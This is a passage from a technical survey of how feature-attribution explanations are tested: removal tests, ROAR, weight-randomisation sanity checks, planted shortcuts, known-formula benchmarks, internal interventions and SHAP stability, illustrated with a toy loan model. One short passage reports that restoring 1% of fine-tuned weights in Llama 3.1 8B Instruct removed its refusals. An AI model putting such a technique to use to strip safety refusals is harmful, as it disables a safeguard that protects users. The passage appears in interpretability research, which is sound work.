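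| Test on the loan model | Better | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | higher | 0.25 | **0.40** |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | higher | **0.65** | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency, top feature | lower | **0.40** | 0.65 |
| Sufficiency, top two | lower | 0.40 | **0.25** |
| Deletion area | lower | **0.342** | 0.375 |
| Insertion area | higher | **0.375** | 0.342 |
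| Infidelity, single features | lower | 0.027 | **0** |
| Infidelity, pairs | lower | **0.027** | 0.053 |
| Faithfulness correlation, single features | higher | −1 | **+1** |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | higher | **+1** | −1 |

Shapley does better on six rows and leave-one-out on four, but the tally is not evidence for either method, since adding another row of either kind would change it. The disagreements all come from the joint effect of income and tenure, which a list with one number per feature cannot express, rather than from noise or an erratic model.

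### Off-distribution inputs

The loan formula gives a sensible score for every combination of features, but a neural network may not. If the network was trained on ordinary photographs, a photograph with half its pixels painted grey is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. When the output drops, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the loss of pixels the model relied on or the strangeness of the picture.

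Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 model classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New models trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the original model failed because it had not been trained on such images.

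Removing inputs in a random order can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy, and so can removing them in the order a bad explanation ranks them. The three basic explanation methods that Hooker and colleagues tested all appeared to work as long as the model was not retrained.

Text has the same problem. Deleting words leaves a broken sentence, and Zhao and Aletras (2023) argue in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that the model is unlikely to process it as it processed the original. The problem seems especially serious for sufficiency, because a handful of isolated words looks even less like normal text than a sentence with a few gaps.

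### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It takes in a whole explanation method and a dataset, not a single explanation:

1. Explain every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
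4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Lower accuracy is better, because it means the method found pixels whose information the new model could not replace. Training and test images now have the same kind of damage, which removes the gap between them.

Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and with an edge detector that ignores the model. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at every level on all three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy copies of a map, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two worked so well.

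*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar split on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 damaged datasets and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The 2021 paper used small images because retraining on larger ones took too much computation. ROAR also cannot score an individual applicant's explanation, because it measures a method's average performance over a dataset.

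More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes, so Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of faithfulness tests. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a fall in accuracy very probably means the removed pixels mattered to the original model too. They also accept that if the input contains the same information twice, accuracy may not fall until both copies are removed.

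Hooker and colleagues demonstrate how differently the original and retrained models can behave. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features, which they count as a success for ROAR.

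But the ROAR paper's formula for the data adds the same noise to all 16 features. A linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 features disrupts this subtraction, so the drop in accuracy without retraining at least partly reflected how the original model worked. The retrained model cancels the noise in another way, so ROAR shows no effect. ROAR is a good test of which features in a dataset contain information, but a weaker test of how a particular model uses them.

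Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR is also biased towards certain shapes. They compared two ways of erasing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which uses the model. One erases scattered random pixels, and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total size.

| Share of image erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
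|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle scores very well on ROAR because a retrained model can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot infer a whole missing object, such as a bird. Song and colleagues reasoned that blurring a map should therefore improve its score, since blurring makes the highlighted areas more solid. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

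Song and colleagues also give a small example with two random bits, where the label is a copy of the first bit. Some maps mark the first bit and others the second, depending on the model. A map that always marks the first bit contains no information about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the original maps because removing the first bit always removes the information needed to predict the label.

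This casts some doubt on the two winners in the original study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods' maps were more scattered, so part of the winners' lead may come from the shape of the regions they remove. The 2021 paper raises the same possibility about the smooth maps at the top of its ranking. The paper's own method caught up with them after its map was smoothed.

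### Filling in realistic values

Instead of retraining the model, a tester can fill the gap with something plausible. Sarpong and Commey contrast two main kinds of value function. One fills in reference values, like the rule used so far for the loan model. The other averages the output over the values that the missing features actually take when the known ones are as observed:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X(S) = x(S) ]

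This keeps the inputs realistic. But the tester has to estimate the averages, and with many features, few or no real cases may match the known values. The tester then needs a second model to generate the missing values, and that model's errors affect the score. The two definitions agree in general only if the features are independent.

The realistic version also measures something different from the original test. Suppose everyone in the lender's records with a long job tenure has a good income. Setting the applicant's income to 0 then creates a person who appears nowhere in the records, which this remedy is meant to avoid. Given the long tenure, the realistic replacement for the missing income is a good income, so the score stays at 0.75 and the comprehensiveness of income falls from 0.40 to zero.

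If half of all applicants have savings, regardless of their income and tenure, removing savings lowers the score to 0.625 on average, a drop of 0.125. The Shapley attribution, which identifies savings, now wins the test it lost before, yet the model still multiplies by income. With realistic filling, a drop shows how much the model's output depends on information that the other features cannot supply. That may be what a data scientist wants to know, but the test would miss a feature the lender has no right to use if a permitted feature predicts it well.

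Petsiuk and colleagues found the same trade-off when blurring small patches failed to hide their contents from the model. A more natural replacement restores more of the removed information.

### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras tried to make the removal gentler. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Their method sets some of these numbers to zero at random instead of deleting the word. If a(i) is the attribution of word i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then each number in the word's vector survives with probability

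- a(i) for soft sufficiency, so that important words stay mostly intact
- 1 − a(i) for soft comprehensiveness, so that important words suffer most

The scores then compare the model's outputs before and after masking, as the ordinary versions do, and divide by the drop for a blank input. Higher is better for both normalised scores. Soft masking needs no k and uses the whole attribution. Two attributions with the same top two words get the same ordinary score even if they rank those words differently, but their soft scores can differ.

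To check whether this was an improvement, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each test scored a real attribution above a random one for the same text, across four datasets and five explanation methods. Soft comprehensiveness scored the real attribution higher in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2% of cases, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but even 52.9% is barely above chance. Either the tests are poor or many of the real attributions are, and this experiment can't show which.

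Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in a later version of the method, which keeps or blanks whole words. It uses each word's attribution score directly as the probability of keeping that word, so an attribution method that gives larger scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews, with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention weights kept 17 and integrated gradients 18. The random scores therefore reached 0.132 for soft sufficiency, higher than every real attribution method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

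The loan model has the same bias. If each feature is kept with probability equal to its attribution, Shapley keeps 0.65 features on average and leave-one-out keeps 1.05. The average score is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.179 for Shapley and 0.227 for leave-one-out. These averages recover 12% and 19% of the 0.65 difference in score between the blank application and the full one. Leave-one-out scores higher largely because its attributions are too large, which is also why it failed the sum check.

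Huang and Chan's correction fixes the amount kept. They raise all the attributions of a method to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

( a(1)^α + a(2)^α + … + a(m)^α ) / m = π

where m is the number of words. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

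If π is set to 0.35 for the loan model, leave-one-out needs no adjustment because its average is already 0.35. The Shapley values need α ≈ 0.69 to reach that average, which turns them into probabilities of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.33. Shapley now recovers 22% and leave-one-out still recovers 19%, so the correction reverses the result. At π = 0.8, leave-one-out is narrowly ahead again, with 71% against 70%. Sweeping over π at least shows such reversals, which a single setting would hide.

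After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models that Huang and Chan tested, as they should. But they still beat three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. Most methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

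They also offer a version that freezes the model's attention weights at their values for the original text. Masking a word then changes only the content that the word supplies, not how much weight the model gives each word. This tests something narrower, but it removes one way in which a damaged text can disrupt the model.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ. Without BoolQ, its average on that model falls from 0.92 to 0.55, just behind the value zeroing method at 0.57. All the methods, including the random one, scored above 1.5 on BoolQ with that model. A score above 1 means that the partly masked text pushed the output further from the original than a blank text did. The model was probably reacting again to an input unlike anything it had seen, since lost information cannot easily explain such a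 score. Huang and Chan accept that soft masking has not solved this problem.

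## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known

When an explanation does badly on an input-removal test, either the explanation is wrong or the model handled the altered input poorly. Researchers can reduce this doubt by using a model they already know something about. They erase what the model learned, train it to rely on one word, write its formula themselves, or switch off some of its internal parts.

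### Scrambling what the model learned

A network's weights are the numbers it acquires during training. Replacing them with random numbers erases everything the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea:

1. Explain a set of images using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same images again.
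3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produced the same heat map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

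Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave the same maps no matter how many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model.

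Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input pass this test depends on how the maps are compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison took the sign of each value into account. Both methods multiply by the input, so a bright object on a dark background shows up in the map even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

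A faithful explanation of what a network learned must pass this test, but an unfaithful one can also pass. Suppose a faulty program swaps the two weights in the loan formula, so it attributes 0.40 to savings and 0.125 each to income and tenure. If the tester changes the weights to 0.60 for savings and 0.05 for the joint effect, the program returns 0.05 for savings and 0.30 each for income and tenure. Every attribution is wrong in both cases, even though the attributions change substantially with the weights and add up to the correct total of 0.65 each time.

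Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, under a standard measure of image similarity, maps of unrelated random noise get close to the best possible score. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as gradient maps.

They also argue that a good explanation should stay partly the same during the test. The test randomizes layers starting from the output, so the early layers stay intact for most of its stages. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, and the lake should stay unmarked whether the later layers are trained or random. This argument is convincing for a partly randomized network, but it doesn't justify a method whose maps persist when every weight is random.

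Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer a defence that also covers that case. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a map might reasonably highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determines the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient. They conclude that the test may be too weak to tell the methods apart.

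The similarity measure can also decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer that produces its own heat maps. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963 out of 1, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP returned blank, uniform maps for a fully scrambled network, and the paper sets the similarity to zero in such cases. A uniform map is a fair description of a network that no longer responds to the image, but the zero score is a convention rather than a measurement.

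Recent papers use the test more modestly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a control group. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to emotional photographs in a dead fish. The tester scores the explanation of the trained network, applies the same method to B random copies, scores those explanations in the same way, and calculates

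p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

An attribution's score could be the correlation between its values and the measured effects of interventions. An attribution that was only noise would gain nothing under this scheme, because it would score no better on the trained network than on the random networks.

The paper's own experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early transformer, distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random copies, so comparing the probes only with chance would have been misleading.

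Scrambling weights needs no training, only one more explanation per image at each stage. The owner of a deployed model can run the test on a copy, but an outsider who can only send queries cannot. The label test requires the training data and a full training run. Neither test plants anything artificial, so a failure applies directly to the network in question, as long as the explanation should have changed for that task.

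### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that a model picks up from its training data and that fails elsewhere. Some film-review classifiers, for example, largely ignore the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether explanations expose shortcuts by planting some:

1. Insert invented marker words into copies of real texts, and label each copy according to the marker, whatever the text says.
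2. Train one model on the original texts plus these copies, and a second model on the originals alone.
3. Measure both models' accuracy on new texts that all contain the marker.
4. Explain the first model's outputs on those texts, and check whether the marker ranks at the top.

The third step confirms that the model relies on the marker. Models trained with the altered copies averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, while models trained without them scored 50%, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict the label.

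Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut: a single marker, a marker that counts only if another special word is present, and a pair of markers whose order determines the label. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, calculated from the top word for the single marker and the top two for the others. The results below are for short film-review sentences. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.

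| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

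A random ranking of a 20-word sentence would rank a single marker first about 5% of the time, so even 0.29 is better than chance. But a developer who relied on gradient × input to debug BERT would miss most single-word shortcuts, which are the easiest kind to find.

Small choices in the set-up matter as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a vector, with one number for each number in the word's own vector. Scoring words by the norm of this gradient gives a precision of 0.99 on BERT's single marker, while scoring them by its average gives about 0.4. Replacing the zero reference in integrated gradients with BERT's own blank-word symbol raises that method's precision from 0.29 to 0.71.

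Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking a missed word lies. On a set of comments labelled for toxicity, the length and the mean of the LSTM's gradient had similar precision for ordered pairs, 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both markers, a reader would need to go through 13 words on average using the length and 21 using the mean.

The known answer is somewhat uncertain for the ordered pair. Every test text contains both markers, so a model could be 100% accurate by responding only to whichever came first, and a faithful explanation of that model would leave out the second marker. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this shortcut by adding lone markers to some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but the accuracy check can't rule it out.

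The protocol requires two training runs for each combination of dataset, shortcut and type of model. Developers cannot apply it to a deployed model, because planting the shortcut produces a different model. They can train a similar model with the shortcut, find out which explanation method works on it, and use that method on the original.

These results may not carry over to natural shortcuts. The markers are unnatural words that determine the label perfectly, while a natural shortcut may be spread over several ordinary words and sway the model only slightly. Results don't carry over reliably even between planted shortcuts. On long film reviews, the precision of gradient × input for the LSTM falls from 1.00 with a single marker to 0.35 with a marker in context. A method that misses a planted marker is unlikely to find anything subtler, but finding the marker is only weak evidence that the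 method will find natural shortcuts.

The figures come from one run of each model, and both types of model are now dated, so the protocol is more useful than its ranking of methods. Researchers have extended the idea to written explanations. For example, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) inserts information pointing to an answer and checks whether the model reports relying on it.

### Models with a known formula

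The loan model allows a more direct test, which Nauta and colleagues call a white box check. The tester applies an explanation method to a readable model as if it were unreadable, then compares the explanation with the model's formula. *ShapBPT* (2026) does this for images with a model that outputs the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible. The paper also tests a real network, but the correct map for that network is uncertain because it might recognise an object from one part of it or from something merely correlated with it. The simple model removes that uncertainty, but it can't be used to test Grad-CAM and related methods, which need a neural network.

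A known formula can have more than one correct attribution. Shapley values and leave-one-out give different numbers for the loan formula, and both are correct. A white box check is therefore most conclusive where the conventions agree. For example, a tester could add the applicant's postcode to the form but leave it out of the formula. If removing a feature means setting it to its reference value, both conventions give the postcode exactly zero, so any other number is an error.

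These checks take almost no computation, but they test the explanation method and its software, not a deployed network. A method is broken if it fails on a three-feature formula, but it may still fail on a large network after passing that test.

### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

Many benchmarks generate data from a known rule, train an ordinary model on the data, and score explanations of the model against the rule. This is a mistake because it assumes that the model learned the rule.

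Suppose a lender's records follow the loan formula, but every past applicant had either both a good income and a long job tenure or neither. A network trained on these records could learn

approval score = 0.10 + 0.25 × savings + 0.40 × income

and predict every record perfectly while ignoring tenure. The faithful attribution for the applicant with all three features is then 0.25, 0.40 and 0. A benchmark based on the original rule would mark this down for leaving out tenure, and would give full coverage to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, which credits a feature the network doesn't use.

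Moustafa's benchmark has this weakness, and so does *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026), which takes its correct answers from the rules that generated the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) is more careful and scores only the test cases that the network classified correctly (roughly 840 to 920 of every 1,000). Nauta and colleagues advise reporting a model's accuracy before assuming that it learned the intended reasoning. Both precautions guard against a network that learned badly, but not against one like the loan network above, which gets every record right for a different reason than the intended one.

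It is safer to assume only that some parts of an image are irrelevant. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* puzzles. The backgrounds contain no information about the shape, so a map that highlights them is clearly wrong. The benchmark also treats the whole shape as the correct map, which is less certain because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

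The best designed of the recent benchmarks is in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026). It distinguishes the rule in the data from the model's behaviour, and measures the model's behaviour directly. It builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The correct importance of a part is the drop in the trained model's output when that part is removed and the background behind it shows through. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not outside the training distribution.

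Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this to silhouettes, to time series made by tracing a bird's outline, and to tables of numbers. Their time-series model is poor, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63 out of 1. The test still works, because even a poor model has a definite response to a missing wing. They tested nine explanation methods and reported significant limitations.

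The design deals with off-distribution inputs, but its "ground truth" is a leave-one-out score. In the loan model it would be 0.25, 0.40 and 0.40, and the Shapley values would be marked wrong. The version for tables has a further problem, because it lowers each feature by only one hundredth of its range. The saturated model from the section on completeness, 1 − exp(−5x), changes by just 0.0003 when x falls from 1 to 0.99, although the entire output comes from x. The comparison is also uneven. On images, LIME used 1,500 samples and KernelSHAP only 25, so a low score for KernelSHAP there would be weak evidence about Shapley values.

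Building such a benchmark requires control over the data and the training, so researchers can't build one for a model already in use. The results apply best to models with similarly separable features. Few real datasets include a second version of every case with one part cleanly missing.

### Switching parts off inside the model

Input tests cannot distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. Suppose one program computes the joint effect of income and tenure in a single unit, which adds 0.40 to an applicant's score, while another uses two identical units that add 0.20 each. Both programs give every possible applicant the same score, but switching off one unit lowers this applicant's score by 0.40 in the first program and by 0.20 in the second. These drops provide a check on attributions that assign numbers to internal units.

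In a real network, the tester can set a component to zero or to its average value, as Wang and colleagues did with the attention heads of GPT-2 small, or replace its value with the one it takes on a different input. The tester then records the change in output and compares it with the attribution. The input remains an ordinary sentence or photograph, unlike the broken texts in the deletion tests, but the combination of values inside the network may be unusual.

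According to Arora and colleagues, measuring the effect of each component by intervening on it takes one run of the model per component. Fully accounting for how n components work together would take 2ⁿ runs, which is feasible only for the smallest sets. Gradients can estimate the effect of every component in a single backward pass, but the estimates are sometimes poor, so they need to be checked against real interventions.

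Arora and colleagues also apply the approach to a natural behaviour, the refusals of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method ranks the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights by how much they contribute to refusing. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed the refusals and left the model's other abilities intact. This is strong evidence that those changes matter, but the method had searched for weights with this effect, and a different 1% might have worked too.

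A missing effect is harder to interpret. When a tester switches off a component, a backup may take over, as happened in GPT-2 small. The output then barely changes even though the model had been using the component, so an attribution that gave the component a large value would look wrong. Switching off groups of components reduces this risk but takes more computation.

Strengthening a component can also test an attribution. If the attribution gives the component a large positive contribution to some word, turning that component up should make the word more likely. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B to make such interventions easy. Just before the output, a layer splits each word's raw score exactly into the contributions of human-readable concepts and a remainder that those concepts don't capture. A user can amplify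 or suppress any of the concepts. The model was also trained to handle masked words, so removing a word doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of input.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But the exact split covers only the final step before the output, so how earlier layers arrive at the concepts still needs testing. The remainder also has no readable label.

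Internal interventions require access to the model's weights, but they work on a deployed model without retraining and can be applied to a single output. They can also examine behaviour the model learned naturally, so there is no gap between a planted case and a real one. They directly test the role of the model's internal parts. Attributions to internal features can therefore be compared with interventions directly, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does for SHAP, but attributions to inputs such as income also need an input test because they don't describe internal parts.

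## Checking whether explanations are consistent

Consistency checks compare explanations with each other, whereas faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. A disagreement between explanations therefore shows that something changed, but not which explanation is right. The tester can vary the random seed, the input, the model or the explanation method, or can compare a written explanation with the answer it accompanies. Before each check, the tester has to decide whether the explanation should stay the same.

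Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper uses "consistency" differently, as the name of one of its three desirable properties. If a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution must not fall. For example, if the lender raises the joint effect of income and tenure from 0.40 to 0.60, income's Shapley value rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which the axiom allows. The axiom concerns exact values for two different models, so a method can satisfy it in theory and still give a different answer each time it runs.

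### The same input explained twice

Many SHAP programs estimate Shapley values from random samples. Suppose a program draws ten feature orders for the loan applicant at random, with repeats allowed. In each order, whichever of income and tenure comes later gets the full 0.40, while savings always gets 0.25. If the same feature comes later in at least seven of the ten orders, it averages at least 0.28 and ranks above savings. Income or tenure outranks savings in 34% of runs with ten orders and in about 1% of runs with 100. No number of orders can determine whether income or tenure ranks second, because their exact values are equal.

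The simplest measure of such noise is the distance between the two lists of numbers, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. People mostly read the top of the list, so other measures use only the ranking. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-ranked features in two runs,

top-k Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four distinct features, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings, also depends on the order of the features. It measures the overlap of the top-one lists, the top-two lists and so on, and averages the results with more weight on the early ranks.

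Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to repeated runs of SHAP in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They explained each input five times, each time filling in missing features from a different random draw of 100 training rows, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one example, a model confidently turned down a loan applicant. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. A lender required to state the principal reasons for the refusal could have given the applicant either list.

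How much the explanations varied between runs depended on the dataset. For a transformer trained on 45,000 borrower records, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. Explanations could vary even for predictions made with high confidence.

The results also depended on the choice of measure. In the experiment with the borrower records, almost none of the distances exceeded a baseline computed from randomly generated attributions, but 49% of the top-three comparisons exceeded the corresponding baseline. Distance misses changes of order that an applicant would notice. Ranking measures exaggerate small changes, because they count a swap between two nearly equal features as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues suspect that near-ties explain much of the instability they found,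 so it helps to report the gap between neighbouring features along with the ranking.

Replacing the random rows with a summary of the training data, such as the centres of clusters, made runs agree much better. But on the borrower records, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from the list for the full training data by more than the baseline. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for random rows. The summary changes the value function, so the program consistently estimates a different quantity.

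The noise between runs also limits how small a difference any other comparison can detect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this "seed-noise floor" for SHAP and LIME. If the explanations from two runs on one applicant differ as much as the explanations for two applicants, the difference between the applicants can't be distinguished from noise. Measuring the floor can take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for a single run over 9,000 borrowers.

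### Similar inputs

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, paired it with a measure of how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the attribution for the input x, r is a small radius chosen by the tester, and the double bars stand for distance. A lower score means a steadier explanation. In practice, a program tries a random sample of neighbours, so it may miss the worst one and report too low a score.

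The formula contains no term for the model's output, so it penalizes an explanation for changing even when the output changes too. In the loan model, the smallest possible change is to switch one feature. If the applicant loses the long job tenure, the score drops from 0.75 to 0.35. Income's Shapley value drops from 0.20 to 0 because income adds nothing without tenure. Tenure's value also drops to 0, so the attribution moves by 0.28, the largest move that switching one feature can cause. The same change moves the leave-one-out attribution by 0.57.

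A constant explanation that gave every applicant 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 would have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. For the applicant without tenure, these values would add up to 0.65, but the actual difference from the reference is only 0.25. Yeh and colleagues make the same point and warn against lowering sensitivity for its own sake.

Moderate smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad's averaging cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. In theory, an attribution that changes much more sharply than the model's output must predict that output badly for some nearby inputs, and averaging removes some of the excess sharpness.

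Steadier explanation methods are not always more faithful. On ImageNet photographs, the steadiest method that Yeh and colleagues tested was a smoothed version of guided backpropagation, with a max-sensitivity of 0.41 and an infidelity of 0.15. The method with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the worst max-sensitivity, 1.33. Yeh and colleagues designed that method to minimise infidelity, so its low score is expected, but it shows that a method can predict the output well while being much less steady. Guided backpropagation itself produced the same maps after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network. In Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, LIME was steadier than KernelSHAP in one group of models, with an average sensitivity of 0.181 against 1.362, but had the lowest faithfulness score of the three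 methods tested.

Max-sensitivity is most informative for changes to inputs the model doesn't use. For instance, changing the unused postcode on the loan form should not alter any attribution. For other changes, the tester should report the change in output next to the change in the explanation.

### Models that are equally good

Sarpong and Commey list the axiom of "implementation invariance", which requires that two models get identical attributions if they compute the same function, even in different ways. Shapley values satisfy it, provided the value function is the same, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

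The axiom counts two models as the same function only if they agree on every input, including inputs no real applicant could have. Suppose a programmer rewrites the loan formula with tenure squared. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every possible applicant gets the same score, and the Shapley values do not change. But integrated gradients also uses fractional inputs, for which the two formulas differ, so it now gives income 0.13 and tenure 0.27 instead of 0.20 each. This does not violate the axiom, but a lender whose inputs are all yes-or-no would have no reason to expect the change.

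Models with the same accuracy may make their decisions differently. The network that learned to ignore tenure from the lender's incomplete records fits those records as well as the true formula does, but its attributions should differ from the formula's. The tester therefore has to find out whether a difference between two explanations reflects a difference between the models.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tried to check the consistency of SHAP and LIME explanations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. A group of models that perform about equally well is called a Rashomon set. They then explained 50 test inputs with each method and compared the models in pairs.

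When two models had different top features, Spieker and colleagues shifted each of these features slightly and recorded how much the predictions changed. If the explanations reflect a real difference between the models, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.

| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
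| Of these, not backed by the models' behaviour | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few to measure |
| Rank correlation between attribution and response | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

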